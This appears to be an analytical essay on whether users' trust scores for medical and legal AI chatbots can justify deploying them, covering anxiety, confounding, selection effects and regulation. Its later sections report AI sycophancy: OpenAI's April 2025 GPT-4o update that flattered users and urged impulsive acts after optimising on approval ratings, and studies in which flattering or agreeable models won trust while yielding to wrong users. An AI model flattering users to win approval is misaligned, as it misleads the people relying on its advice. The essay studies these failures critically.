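Anxiety about a medical or legal problem is separate from anxiety about using a chatbot. A man waiting for a biopsy result may be terrified of cancer but at ease with chatbots. The Short Health Anxiety Inventory is a common measure of long-running worry about illness. To measure how he feels while he waits, a researcher would more likely use the State-Trait Anxiety Inventory (STAI), which has one half for state anxiety (anxiety felt at the moment) and one for trait anxiety (a lasting tendency to feel anxious). A legal aid clinic could give the state questions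 to a tenant facing eviction, but her answers would not show whether she was afraid of losing her home or of relying on a chatbot.

Anxiety may have opposite effects depending on what a person is anxious about. According to *Advice from artificial intelligence*, a 2024 review, people who are anxious about a decision are more likely to ask other people for advice, while people who are anxious about technology trust it less and find it less useful. A frightened patient who also dislikes AI might want advice but be reluctant to take it from an AI.

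There is little evidence on anxiety as a lasting trait. *Exploring Teenagers' Trust in AI Chatbots* (2025), a study of Chinese middle-school students, found no clear overall link between social anxiety and trust in AI. Higher social anxiety went with lower trust only among students older than about 16 and a half. These results are weak evidence about adults with a medical or legal problem, because fear of social situations is very different from fear of cancer or eviction.

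### Explanations that calm some users and alarm others

Yang and Sundar ran a preregistered experiment in which 346 participants interacted with a human or AI doctor who either explained the diagnosis or did not. Participants who were more anxious about AI also had more state anxiety. When the AI doctor explained its diagnosis, state anxiety fell among participants who were very anxious about AI and rose among those who were not. Neither effect was significant with the human doctor.

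The experiment does not show why explanations alarmed some people. Perhaps a calm user accepts a diagnosis of indigestion until the explanation mentions the heart conditions that the AI considered first.

Opposite effects like these can cancel out in an average. If explanations calmed half of a clinic's patients and made the other half more anxious by the same amount, average anxiety would not change, and the clinic might conclude that explanations made no difference. The contrast between the human and AI doctors is less certain because, with only about 87 people in each of the four conditions, the experiment could easily have missed a modest effect of the human doctor's explanations.

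### A correlation without a direction

*Generative AI use before medical visits* (Wójcik, Rulkiewicz and Domienik-Karłowicz, 2026), a Polish survey of 1,044 adults recruited mainly through Instagram, links anxiety more directly to trust. The 519 respondents who had used AI before a medical visit rated how much its information had increased their anxiety about their health and how much they trusted AI. The correlation was −0.54, so people who trusted AI less tended to report a larger increase in anxiety.

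The survey collected all the answers at one time, so it cannot show whether low trust or anxiety came first, as Wójcik and colleagues acknowledge. One woman may have read that her headache could be a tumour, panicked, and then decided that the chatbot was unreliable. Another may never have trusted chatbots, so she stayed worried when one told her that the headache was harmless. Both would report low trust and more anxiety. *An empirical study on the psychological impact of medical AI on patients*, which concerns dental surgery, assumes that trust comes first and models it as a step between the use of AI and patients' anxiety.

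A third factor, such as age, could also produce the −0.54 correlation between trust and the increase in anxiety. Average trust fell from 4.21 out of 5 among AI users aged 25 to 34 to 1.76 among those aged 65 and over, and the correlation between trust and age was −0.76. For age alone to explain the −0.54, its correlation with the increase in anxiety would have to be about 0.71 (0.54 divided by 0.76). That would be very high, so age probably does not explain everything. If age's correlation with the increase in anxiety were 0.4, the correlation between trust and anxiety among people of the same age would still be about −0.39.

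The anxiety question also measured an increase in anxiety rather than its level. A patient who was terrified before using the chatbot and equally terrified afterwards should have chosen a low number. The −0.54 therefore does not show how trust scores would differ between frightened and calm patients.

### When fear counts as distrust

Part of the link between anxiety and trust scores may come from how the questionnaires are worded. Four of TAIGHA's five distrust items are about feeling uncomfortable, distressed, tense or uneasy. Kopka and colleagues defined the emotional part of distrust as "negative feelings such as anxiety, unease, or worry" about relying on the advice. In *Anxiety, Advice, and the Ability to Discern*, Gino, Brooks and Schweitzer (2012) checked that a film clip made people anxious by averaging ratings of how anxious, tense and distressed viewers felt. Feeling tense or distressed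 also counts as distrust in TAIGHA.

Suppose a chatbot correctly tells a woman with chest pain to call an ambulance. She is so afraid of dying that she rates each of the four items about feelings one point higher than if she were calm. Her distrust score rises by 0.8 points on a five-point scale, nearly one standard deviation in the validation study, although she thinks no worse of the advice. In the short form, which has two distrust items, rating the one about tension a point higher would raise her score by half a point.

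Kopka and colleagues could reply that unease about advice is part of distrusting it, and that the items ask only about feelings towards the advice, so a careful user would leave out her fear of the heart attack. But a frightened person may not be able to separate the two feelings, and the validation study cannot show whether people do, because it did not include an anxiety questionnaire.

One result suggests that strain unrelated to the assistant affects the distrust score. Distrust correlated at 0.20 with how physically demanding participants found the task, even though the task consisted of reading and clicking. People who report strain on one question may tend to report it on others. Trust correlated more weakly with physical demand, at −0.12, though three of the five trust items also concern feelings. Researchers could test TAIGHA for measurement invariance between anxious and calm patients.

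### Anxiety and taking advice

The best-known evidence that anxiety affects reliance comes from eight experiments by Gino and colleagues, all using advice from people. In the first, 102 students guessed the weights of three strangers from photographs. They then watched either a clip of a mountaineering accident or a documentary about fish, and chose whether to see someone else's guesses before guessing again. Advice was requested by 90% of those who watched the accident and 72% of the others.

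Among the students who asked for advice, the weight of advice was 0.55 in the anxious group and 0.39 in the calm group, so the anxious students moved just over halfway towards the other person's guess. *A meta-analysis of the weight of advice in decision-making* (Bailey, Leon and colleagues, 2022) pooled 129 datasets and found an average of 0.37 when the adviser was described neutrally and 0.48 when the description suggested high-quality advice. The calm students were therefore typical, while the anxious students gave a stranger's guesses more weight than people usually give to an adviser described as good.

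In another experiment, anger made people take less advice, so a bad mood in general cannot explain why anxious participants took more. Gino and colleagues attribute the effect to self-confidence, which was lower among anxious participants. They argue that people who doubt their own judgement rely more on other people's.

A later experiment tested whether anxious people distinguish between good and bad advisers. Researchers asked 118 students to estimate the value of coins in jars and told them that their adviser's earlier estimates had been accurate either 80% or 50% of the time. The advice was the same in both cases.

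| Weight of advice | Adviser accurate 80% of the time | Adviser accurate 50% of the time |
|---|---|---|
| Calm students | 0.34 | 0.11 |
| Anxious students | 0.56 | 0.60 |

Calm students largely ignored the less accurate adviser, but anxious students did not favor the more accurate one. If frightened patients responded to chatbots in the same way, they would follow more advice, good or bad, even from a chatbot with a poor record.

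In another of these experiments, anxious participants rated advice as more accurate and reasonable than calm participants did (5.42 compared with 4.66 out of 7). These experiments do not suggest that anxiety lowers trust. The idea that it lowers trust in AI comes from other research, such as the Polish survey.

There is also reason to be cautious about the results themselves. Harvard revoked Gino's tenure in May 2025, according to GBH News' *In extremely rare move, Harvard revokes tenure and cuts ties* (2025). Pesquisa FAPESP's *Unprecedented punishment for Harvard behavioral scientist accused of falsifying data* (2025) reports that a university investigation had concluded that she intentionally committed misconduct. Gino denies any misconduct, according to Byrne's *After Losing Tenure, Francesca Gino Maintains Her Innocence* (2025).

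The accusations concern other papers and are not evidence that the anxiety results are false, but those results are hard to check. In Many Co-Authors' *Anxiety, Advice, And The Ability To Discern*, an online record of the paper's data, both co-authors state that Gino was involved in collecting the data for five of the eight experiments and that they do not know whether she was involved in the other three. Neither has the data needed to reproduce any of the results. Many Co-Authors publishes these answers without vetting them.

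Replication would be the best check, but no direct replication has come to light. The nearest later studies do not settle the matter:

- *Anxiety increases information-seeking in response to large changes* reports two laboratory studies in which anxiety did not make people seek more information in general. It did so only after large changes. This sits awkwardly with the students' greater appetite for advice, although a new lump would be a large change for most people.
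- Leon, Weidemann and Bailey (2025), in *Age, Anger, and Gratitude*, tried to test how anger and gratitude affect advice-taking in 132 adults, but failed to produce the intended emotions.
- *How Performance Pressure Influences AI-Assisted Decision Making* (2024) comes closest to a test with AI advice. It measured how 302 people relied on an AI, using the ratios RAIR and RSR, and in one condition they had 30 seconds to earn a 50-cent bonus for a correct decision. But people can hurry without being afraid.

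It is therefore plausible that anxiety makes people rely more on AI advice, but these studies do not establish it.

### Trusting less and relying more

If anxiety does raise reliance, it could also lower the same person's trust score. A trust questionnaire measures trust in the assistant, but the decision to follow its advice also depends on the person's alternatives, such as their own judgement. Suppose a woman, when calm, rates a chatbot's judgement of her symptoms at 7 out of 10 and her own at 8, so she follows her own. When frightened, she rates the chatbot's at 6 and her own at 4, so she follows the chatbot's recommendation even though she trusts it less than before. This fits Patton's finding that people used automation more when they were less confident in their own ability.

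A larger example shows what this could do to the statistics. All the numbers in it are invented, and all are in standard deviations. Each extra unit of anxiety lowers trust by 0.4 and directly raises reliance by 0.3, while each extra unit of trust raises reliance by 0.4:

trust = −0.4 × anxiety + other influences

reliance = 0.3 × anxiety + 0.4 × trust + other influences

If the other influences are unrelated to anxiety and to each other, the correlations are:

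trust and reliance: 0.4 + (−0.4 × 0.3) = 0.28

anxiety and reliance: 0.3 + (−0.4 × 0.4) = 0.14

The correlation between trust and reliance is weaker than trust's real effect of 0.4, because some of the users with low trust are anxious people who follow the advice anyway. A developer who knew only the 0.28 would also make the wrong prediction about anxious users:

| User | Average trust | Reliance predicted from trust alone | Actual average reliance |
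|---|---|---|---|
| Anxious (one unit above average) | −0.40 | −0.11 | +0.14 |
| Calm (one unit below average) | +0.40 | +0.11 | −0.14 |

The developer would expect anxious users to follow slightly less advice than average, but they follow slightly more. If the assistant is sometimes dangerously wrong, the developer would underestimate the risk to these users.

Suppose the developer adds a soothing welcome message whose only effect is to lower every user's anxiety by one unit. The trust score rises by 0.4, but reliance on the advice falls by 0.14. This is the opposite of what the argument's second premise would lead the developer to expect.

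Anxiety's direct effect on reliance could also depend on the advice. A frightened person may readily accept advice to go to hospital but reject advice to wait until Monday. If anxiety directly lowered reliance by 0.3 for advice to wait, with the other numbers unchanged, reliance would have a correlation of 0.52 with trust and −0.46 with anxiety. If a hospital pooled both kinds of advice, the resulting correlation would not be accurate for either kind.

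The Polish survey provides weak evidence of this pattern. Women reported a larger increase in anxiety than men (4.06 out of 5, compared with 3.41). They were less likely to have given up a medical visit because an AI suggested they didn't need one (23% compared with 49%), and more likely to ask for further tests or a second opinion (79% compared with 50%). But men and women differ in other ways, including how often they see doctors, so anxiety may not be the reason.

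### Separating anxiety from trust

The easiest remedy is to measure anxiety before the user sees the advice. In the invented example, an analysis that included a perfect measure of anxiety would recover trust's true effect of 0.4. If only 70% of the variation in anxiety scores reflected real differences in anxiety, the estimate would be about 0.36, which is still much closer to 0.4 than the estimate of 0.28 from an analysis that leaves anxiety out.

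Advice can change how anxious people are, so it matters when their anxiety is measured. In *The Use of Artificial Intelligence Chatbots by Newly Diagnosed Cancer Patients*, a 43-year-old woman with breast cancer describes asking an AI about pain during chemotherapy when she could not reach her doctor. Its answers relieved her. A questionnaire completed afterwards would have missed the fear that led her to ask, and her trust rating might have reflected her relief. If a chatbot wrongly tells a man that he has a brain tumour, the error causes his fear, and an analysis that adjusted for that fear could hide some of the damage to his trust.

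A person with chest pain should not have to fill in a questionnaire before getting advice. A health service could use the questionnaire only for less urgent problems, but it would then learn least about the patients who are probably most afraid.

A service comparing two assistants can assign users to them at random, so that each assistant has about the same mix of anxious and calm users. This solves the problem of the travel vaccines and the lumps. With the invented numbers, users who were one standard deviation more anxious would rate the same assistant about 0.3 points lower on TAIGHA's five-point trust scale. Without random assignment, a service could easily mistake that gap for a difference in quality.

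To learn how anxiety affects reliance, researchers would have to change anxiety itself, because anxious and calm people may differ in other ways even when they are randomly assigned to assistants. Frightening patients about their own health would be unethical, but researchers could show volunteers a tense film clip before they judge written cases, or offer a breathing exercise to a random half of worried patients. Promising that a nurse will phone within the hour would be a poor choice. It might calm patients, but it would also give them an alternative to the chatbot, which could change their reliance whether or not they felt calmer.

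Services should also report results for anxious users separately, including how often they follow wrong advice. This needs a lot of data. Suppose a fifth of users are anxious, and 60% of anxious users and 80% of calm users keep a correct first answer after getting wrong advice. To have an 80% chance of detecting that difference, a study would need about 50 anxious users and 200 calm users who answer correctly at first and then get wrong advice. If the assistant is wrong 10% of the time, the study would need at least 2,500 users in total, and more if many of their first answers are wrong.

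None of these studies tested people with legal problems, which is the biggest gap in the evidence. The medical results may not carry over, because fear about a legal case can last for months and rise as a hearing approaches. A legal aid clinic could use that rise to study the effect of anxiety by measuring the same tenant's anxiety, trust and reliance when the eviction papers arrive and again in the week before the hearing. Comparing each tenant with herself would keep lasting differences between people, such as trait anxiety, from affecting the results. The clinic should also record whether the chatbot advised her to settle or to fight, because fear may make tenants prefer whichever option ends the dispute soonest. A lawyer would have to check each piece of advice before the tenant acted on it.

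## Whether a trust score can justify deployment

A health service might use a tested questionnaire, measure patients' anxiety beforehand, assign patients to assistants at random and give every assistant the same plain manner. To choose an assistant by its trust score, the service would still have to rely on the argument's fifth premise, which is that what researchers find among the users of one system also holds when comparing different systems, and continues to hold when developers try to raise the score.

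### Comparing users and comparing assistants

A user's rating of an assistant has roughly three parts:

rating = assistant's general level + user's own leaning + chance

The assistant's general level is the same for everyone who uses it, so it can't explain why one user follows the advice and another doesn't. A correlation among those users comes from differences in their leanings, questions and luck. When a service compares two assistants' average scores, those differences largely cancel out, leaving little but the general level. Most published correlations therefore provide little evidence about the general level, which is the part of the rating that matters for deployment.

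All the advice in the TAIGHA experiment came from one model. The correlation of 0.35 between people's trust and whether they changed their minds is therefore no evidence that a model with a higher average trust score would change more people's minds.

Fewer studies compare systems, and their results are mixed. Scharowski and colleagues found much lower trust in a chatbot that made absurd mistakes, so trust scores can separate a good system from a terrible one. But the lay raters in the study by Afolabi and colleagues hardly distinguished between three models that physicians rated quite differently.

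The ranking can even be reversed. *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap* (Naveed and Fain, 2026) tested one language model with four sets of instructions. The "objective" version was told to put accuracy before agreement and hold its position unless the user offered new evidence or a good reason to change. Two others were told to be agreeable, one mildly and one strongly, and a baseline version had no special instructions. All four answered 53% to 54% of ordinary knowledge questions correctly. In a test where a user kept pushing for a different answer, the objective version finished with the right answer 81.9% of the time, the baseline 59.6% and the strongly agreeable version 8.7%.

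The researchers then asked 200 people to discuss three policy questions, such as whether governments should ban single-use plastics, with one of the four versions. The objective version scored 3.73 out of 5 for trust and the baseline scored 4.26. The strongly agreeable version did not differ significantly from the baseline. A service with a pass mark of 4 would have accepted the baseline and rejected the objective version, which was better at resisting pressure.

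This does not prove that people prefer wrong answers, because the accuracy figures and the trust scores come from different tasks. The policy questions had no right answer, so participants could not see what the objective version did well. Its manner may also have put them off, since they rated it about 0.8 points below the baseline on respect. Still, a patient asking about chest pain usually can't tell which assistant is more accurate either.

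### Two assistants with the same accuracy

A score could rank assistants correctly by how much people rely on them and still favour the wrong one. Take two imaginary assistants that are each right 85% of the time, and follow each through 10,000 consultations:

| | Assistant A | Assistant B |
|---|---|---|
| Trust score (out of 5) | 4.2 | 3.6 |
| Right answers that users follow (of 8,500) | 7,650 (90%) | 7,225 (85%) |
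| Wrong answers that users follow (of 1,500) | 1,200 (80%) | 450 (30%) |
| All answers that users follow | 88.5% | 76.8% |

The trust scores correctly predict that A's users will follow more advice. Compared with B, A leads to 425 more correct answers followed and 750 more errors followed. If R is the average harm from rejecting a correct answer and W is the average harm from following a wrong one, A is better only if:

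425 × R > 750 × W

This requires R to be more than 1.76 times as large as W, which depends on the advice. If the assistants' mistakes mostly send people to hospital needlessly, while much of their correct advice is to go there immediately, then rejecting correct advice could be fatal and following wrong advice would waste an evening, so A would be the better choice. If the mistakes are mostly false reassurance, B is likely to be better. The trust scores and the rates in the table could be identical in both cases.

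B is probably better for a tenant who asks about a court deadline. She may lose her home if she follows a wrong date, whereas doubting a correct one will probably lead her to spend half an hour phoning the court.

The difference between A and B is large even if R and W are equal. If A's users kept following right and wrong advice at the same rates, A would have to be right about 90% of the time to cause no more harm than B does at 85%.

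One ordinary reason B might score lower is that it warns users when it is unsure, for example by telling a patient that it is guessing about a drug interaction and that she should ask a pharmacist. These warnings would lead users to reject more of B's errors, but might also make them trust it less. A developer who removed the warnings could raise B's score to match A's, but users would then reject fewer of its errors.

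### A study that could show the link

To support the fifth premise, researchers would need to compare many assistants, including versions of the same one. They would assign users to assistants at random and give everyone the same set of cases. Each user would record what they planned to do, read the advice, rate their trust and then decide. Doctors or lawyers who did not know the ratings would judge every answer and estimate how much harm each mistake could do. The researchers would then calculate each assistant's average trust score and the average harm from its users' final decisions, and check whether assistants with higher scores led to less harm.

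In a study of whether trust scores correlate with harm across assistants, the sample size is the number of assistants, however many people use each one. With five assistants, a correlation would have to reach about 0.88 to be statistically significant, and with 20, about 0.44. If the true correlation were 0.5, researchers would need about 29 assistants for an 80% chance of detecting it. A company that compares two versions of its product has only one difference in trust and one in harm, which is not enough to establish a general link even with a million users.

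The researchers would also have to test whether the link survives attempts to raise the score. They could ask several development teams to raise an assistant's trust score however they liked, then check whether harm fell as the score rose. Without that step, the study would show only that the score was informative before anyone had a reason to push it up.

### What selection does to a score

Suppose a developer makes 20 versions of an assistant, and the trust score depends slightly on accuracy and heavily on manner:

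score = 0.2 × accuracy + 0.98 × manner

All three are in standard deviations, and accuracy is unrelated to manner. The best of 20 scores will on average be about 1.87 standard deviations above the mean. The winning version will be about 1.83 standard deviations better than average in manner and about 0.37 better in accuracy, which is not a bad result for the developer.

The result is bad if the more charming versions tend to be less accurate. If accuracy and manner have a correlation of −0.3 across the versions, the winner's accuracy will on average be about 0.19 standard deviations below the mean, so the developer would have done better to pick a version at random. The numbers are invented, but a negative correlation is plausible, because the more agreeable versions in Naveed and Fain's tests gave in more often to users who were wrong.

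### The GPT-4o update

OpenAI had a failure of this kind in April 2025, when an update made GPT-4o, a model in ChatGPT, noticeably more sycophantic. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the model flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. OpenAI finished releasing the update on 25 April and began withdrawing it three days later.

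OpenAI trains its models partly by reinforcement learning, which makes a model more likely to produce answers that earn high marks from a set of reward signals. For this update, OpenAI added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. It believes that this and other changes together weakened the main signal that had been holding sycophancy in check. In this early assessment, OpenAI doesn't say how much of the problem the ratings caused.

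OpenAI again relied too heavily on approval ratings when it decided whether to release the update. Its automated tests generally looked good, and the small group of users who tried the new model seemed to like it. Some expert testers said the model's behaviour "felt" slightly off, but OpenAI had no release test for sycophancy. It released the update because of the users' response and later described this as "the wrong call". User feedback had already helped shape the model, so good results in a test based on the same kind of feedback were weak evidence that nothing had gone wrong.

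OpenAI said in its first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, that it had focused too much on short-term feedback and would give more weight to long-term satisfaction. This change should help where users discover their mistakes, but less where the results of bad advice take years to appear.

### Approval ratings and trust scales

A thumbs-up records that a user liked an answer, perhaps because it was funny or short, and the user may have had nothing at stake, whereas on a trust scale users report whether they would depend on the assistant. The GPT-4o case is therefore direct evidence about optimising for approval, but only suggestive about optimising for trust. A defender of trust scores could argue that users are more careful when a question makes them think about relying on the advice.

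Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence*, measured both approval and trust. They asked 800 people to discuss a real conflict from their own lives with either a flattering version of GPT-4o, which treated the user's behaviour as reasonable, or a version that treated it as unjustified. Participants who used the flattering version rated its answers 9% higher for quality, which is a measure of approval. They also rated it 8% higher on "performance trust", an average of items such as "dependable" and "capable", and 9% higher on "moral trust". They were less willing to apologise or make amends than the other participants.

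So the trust scale protected against flattery almost no better than the approval rating did. Participants were also about equally likely to mention objectivity when describing either version, which suggests that many did not recognise the flattery. However, the researchers told the non-flattering version to treat the user's actions as "unreasonable, unjustified, and morally unacceptable", so the gap in trust may partly reflect dislike of its harshness. A more balanced version might have scored closer to the flattering one.

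Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026) published the work in *Science* under the same title and added an experiment in which some participants believed that a person had written the reply. Flattery shifted participants' judgement of the conflict about as much whether they believed the reply came from a person or an AI. Telling users that they are talking to a machine may therefore not be enough to protect them.

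### Why flattery may have a ceiling

Conlon and Schwardmann (2026), in *AI Sycophancy and Decisions*, found evidence that users do not always reward more flattery. If they did, developers who chased ratings would keep making their AIs more flattering. The researchers gave 1,500 people ten decisions each from a set of 30, such as how to invest money or how much to share with a stranger. Participants said which way they were leaning, and some then talked to an AI before deciding.

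The ordinary AI was already sycophantic, giving 63% more arguments for the user's leaning than against it. But its advice still brought people with opposite leanings closer together, and it made answers more accurate on questions that had a correct one. When Conlon and Schwardmann instructed the AI to be even more sycophantic, participants found it less useful and less enjoyable. They also tested 102 other models and found no sign that newer ones were more sycophantic. They suggest that current models may already be near the level of sycophancy that users like best.

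Other evidence suggests a stronger preference for flattery. In *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (2026), which followed users for weeks, most people chose a sycophantic AI over more balanced ones because the conversation was easy and they felt understood, not because of the quality of its advice.

Naveed and Fain's agreeable versions scored no higher than the baseline, and Conlon and Schwardmann's extra flattery put people off. Together, these findings suggest that flattery raises trust scores only up to roughly the amount in today's assistants. If that is right, a trust score is more likely to discourage developers from reducing flattery than to encourage them to add more. The objective version scored about half a point below the baseline, and a developer whose bonus depends on the score has a reason to avoid that loss. None of these experiments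 tested medical or legal advice, so the size of the drop in score there is unknown.

### From a ranking to a decision

The fifth premise therefore holds only for large and obvious differences between systems, and it is least reliable when developers are trying to raise the score. The other premises have mostly modest support. A defender of the argument might reply that a chain of modest links can still provide some support, because if trust correlates with reliance and reliance correlates with good outcomes, then trust should correlate with good outcomes.

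It need not. If two correlations in a chain are r₁ and r₂, the correlation between the two ends can lie anywhere in this range:

r₁r₂ ± √[(1 − r₁²)(1 − r₂²)]

If both correlations are 0.35, the correlation between trust and outcomes could be anywhere from about −0.75 to 1. Higher trust could therefore go with much worse outcomes, even though both correlations are positive. If the two are equal, each would have to be above 0.71 to rule out a negative correlation between trust and outcomes, which is far higher than the figure for TAIGHA. The extreme values are unlikely in practice, but because they are possible, researchers have to measure trust and outcomes in the same study instead of combining results from different ones.

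Even if all five premises were true, they would not show that a system is fit to deploy, because they are all about comparisons, such as whether higher scores go with better advice. If every available assistant misses one heart attack in five, the most trusted one may be the best of them and still be unfit to advise people with chest pain.

The standard for deploying an assistant also depends on what people would do without it. An assistant that is right 85% of the time may be a poor substitute for a lawyer but a great help to a tenant who would otherwise guess. A trust score of 4.2 doesn't show which case applies to a particular user. To learn whether the assistant helps, a service would need to compare people who have it with similar people who don't.

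### What deployers have measured

Clinical studies usually collect patients' ratings alongside other evidence. *A prospective clinical feasibility study of a conversational diagnostic AI* (Brodeur, Koshy and colleagues, 2026), which tested Google's AMIE, used the General Attitudes towards AI Scale, which covers AI as a whole. A patient could finish the study with a better opinion of AI but be no more willing to rely on AMIE. The rise in "trust" that Google Research reported is therefore not quite a measure of trust in AMIE itself, which a case for deployment would need.

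Two details of the study make the ratings harder to interpret. Straight after the chat, a supervising physician spoke to each patient to answer questions and correct any errors. Patients completed the questionnaire only after this conversation, so their ratings may partly reflect the doctor's reassurance. Halfway through the study, the team also replaced AMIE's underlying model with a faster one because AMIE was responding slowly. They expected little loss of quality, but the overall result combines ratings from patients who used different models.

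The evidence about AMIE's advice came from physicians' reviews, which assessed things patients could not have judged from the conversation. Eight weeks after each appointment, physicians reviewed the patient's records to establish the final diagnosis. It was on AMIE's list of possible diagnoses in 88 of 98 cases and at the top in 55. Other physicians compared AMIE's plans for tests and treatment with those of the primary care doctors, without knowing which were which. They found no significant difference in safety but rated AMIE's plans as less practical and less cost-effective.

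A patient's rating can be good evidence when the claim is about her experience. Tao, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions*, ran a randomised trial with 2,069 people at two hospitals in China. In two of the three groups, a chatbot called PreA took the patient's history and wrote a report for the specialist. The trial had three main outcomes:

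- The average consultation lasted 3.14 minutes for patients who used PreA on their own, compared with 4.41 minutes for those who did not use it.
- Specialists rated the report's value for coordinating care at 3.69 out of 5, compared with 1.73 for the usual one, which gave only age and sex.
- Patients rated how easy it was to communicate at 3.99 out of 5, compared with 3.44.

Patients knew whether they had used the chatbot, which may have influenced their answers, but they are the best judges of whether they found communication easy. Tao and colleagues did not list trust among the patients' ratings. They examined PreA's medical judgement by comparing its reports with the specialists' notes, not by using the patients' ratings.

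Other studies rely more on approval. The main outcome in *Patients prefer ChatGPT to institutional websites for questions on radiation-based imaging exams* was patients' satisfaction with written answers, and the study measured trust with a single statement, "I trust the information presented in the text". Professional training may not make satisfaction a better guide to quality. *Real World Human-LLM Interactions* reports that physicians' satisfaction with answers to real clinical questions did not correlate with the accuracy or relevance of the literature cited in those answers. The study did not check whether the answers themselves were right, so this finding applies only to the quality of the cited literature.

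The UK government faced a similar choice with GOV.UK Chat, an assistant that uses official web pages to answer questions on subjects such as tax and business rules. In January 2024, the Government Digital Service reported that nearly 70% of users in a pilot found the answers useful and just under 65% were satisfied. But it judged the answers not accurate enough for a government website, and continued to develop and test the system. It also found that some users dismissed the risk of errors because they trusted the GOV.UK name. A trust score from those users would have measured the website's reputation as well as the chatbot's quality.

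### What regulators ask for

The US Food and Drug Administration accepts some questionnaires as evidence for claims about medical products. Its 2009 guidance defines a patient-reported outcome as a report about a patient's health condition that comes directly from the patient, such as how bad her pain is. The agency looks for evidence that the questionnaire measures what the claim is about, works for the patients concerned, gives consistent results and can detect change.

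A trust score would not count as a patient-reported outcome under this definition, because trust in an assistant is not a health condition. The guidance is still a useful model. By its standards, TAIGHA might eventually support the claim that patients trust an assistant's advice, but not that the advice makes them healthier. To support that second claim, a company would have to measure patients' health.

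Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act requires systems classed as high-risk to be designed so that people can oversee them effectively. Those people must be able to remain aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely automatically or too much on a system's output. A trust score would not show that a provider had met this requirement. A doctor who gives a triage system 5 out of 5 may have good reasons, or she may have stopped checking it. The provider would have to see what she does when the system is wrong to know which is true.

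The requirement also leaves out many of the people most at risk because it covers only the oversight of high-risk systems. Kieslich and colleagues explain that the Act treats AI mediation of legal disputes as high-risk, but not an ordinary citizen's use of AI for legal advice. A tenant who asks a chatbot about her eviction, for example, is the only person overseeing its answer.

Kieslich and colleagues give a different reason for listening to the public. They argue that how much risk is acceptable is partly a question of values, which companies and experts should not settle alone. This is a good reason to ask people which mistakes they could tolerate in return for free advice, but a trust questionnaire doesn't measure that. Someone may trust a legal chatbot with her own parking fine and still object to a court service offering the chatbot to everyone.

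### Good uses for a trust score

The best argument for trust scores is that they can give an early sign of too little trust, which can be harmful. An assistant that correctly tells people to go to hospital does no good if they ignore it. Raees and Papangelis note that researchers have studied this problem less than over-reliance. In *“Digital Clinicians” Performing Obesity Medication Self-Injection Education* (2025), a small trial on teaching patients to inject a medicine, people taught by a "digital clinician" reported less trust in their teacher than the control group did. A clinic that gets this result should check whether those patients are injecting the medicine at home and doing it correctly.

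A low score is a reason to investigate, but not necessarily to withdraw the assistant. Patients may distrust it because it makes mistakes, refuses to flatter them, or was the subject of a lawsuit they read about. Each cause needs a different response, and making the assistant friendlier wouldn't address any of them well.

Trust scores can also help explain observed behaviour, because they add information that a log of behaviour lacks. Suppose 40% of the patients whom an assistant tells to call an ambulance don't call one. If those who don't call report low trust, the service should look at how the assistant gives its advice. If they report high trust, the obstacle is more likely to be money, childcare or fear of hospitals, and rewriting the advice would probably achieve little.

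Comparisons between groups are useful for a similar reason. In the Polish survey by Wójcik and colleagues, people aged 65 and over trusted AI far less than young adults did. A service that plans to replace its telephone line with a chatbot would want to know this, because its older patients might stop asking for help. Before relying on this difference, the service would have to check that the questionnaire measures trust the same way in both age groups.

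Monitoring one assistant over time avoids some of the problems of comparing different assistants, provided that the users and questions stay much the same. If ratings have a standard deviation of 0.9, a service would need about 1,270 ratings before an update and 1,270 after it for an 80% chance of detecting a change of 0.1. A sudden fall in trust might mean that something has broken. If trust rises after an update but accuracy doesn't, the assistant may have become more flattering, as GPT-4o did.

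Researchers have begun to build tools that watch trust and trustworthiness together. Ding, Herbaut and Salinesi (2026), in *CRiDiT*, describe a prototype chatbot that estimates both on a scale from 0 to 1 throughout a conversation:

gap = estimated trust − estimated trustworthiness

A large positive gap indicates too much trust, and a large negative gap indicates too little. In either case, the prototype displays a warning and prompts the model to respond. The trust estimate gives about 85% of the weight to whether the user accepts the system's output and about 15% to the user's own ratings. It is sensible to use ratings this way, as a minor addition to behaviour.

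The weak point is the estimate of trustworthiness, which starts from a general benchmark score instead of evidence about the task. A human observer then adjusts it by judging each event in the conversation, but a hospital could not have someone observe every chat. Ding and colleagues tested the prototype in only 15 sessions, which covered hiring, finance and law. The gap between trust and trustworthiness narrowed in all six cases where the system corrected itself after a user had trusted it too much, but six cases are too few to show that the method works.

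### What to measure alongside trust

A service that reports a trust score should report at least these measures with it:

| Measure | How to obtain it |
|---|---|
| Accuracy, with serious errors counted separately | Doctors or lawyers judge a random sample of answers, plus extra emergencies and deadlines |
| Over-reliance and under-reliance | Users record their plan before the advice and their decision after it |
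| Benefit compared with no assistant | The service gives a random half of users the assistant first and follows up both halves |
| Resistance to pressure | Testers play down symptoms or insist on a wrong answer, and record whether the advice changes |
| Reasons for relying on the advice | Users report their anxiety, their confidence in their own judgement and what else they could have done |

Raees and Papangelis would also measure reliance repeatedly, since most studies record it only in one-off interactions. A patient may check an assistant's first few answers carefully and stop checking after ten good ones. The service should therefore compare new users with experienced ones and repeat the tests whenever the developer changes the model.

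Expert review of a sample of answers is affordable, although people sometimes defend trust scores on the ground that such review costs too much. If a doctor needs five minutes per answer, she can judge 1,000 answers in about 83 hours, or roughly two weeks' work. If she finds no dangerous errors, the true rate could still be as high as about 3 in 1,000, by the usual 95% standard. At that rate, an assistant that answers 10,000 people a day could give dangerous advice to about 30 of them. The sample should therefore include extra emergencies, where such errors do the most damage.

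Before seeing any results, the service should also decide what would stop a launch. After the GPT-4o update, OpenAI committed to blocking releases over problems such as hallucination and deception, even when user tests look good. A hospital could similarly set a limit on missed emergencies and block any assistant that exceeds it, however high the assistant's trust score.
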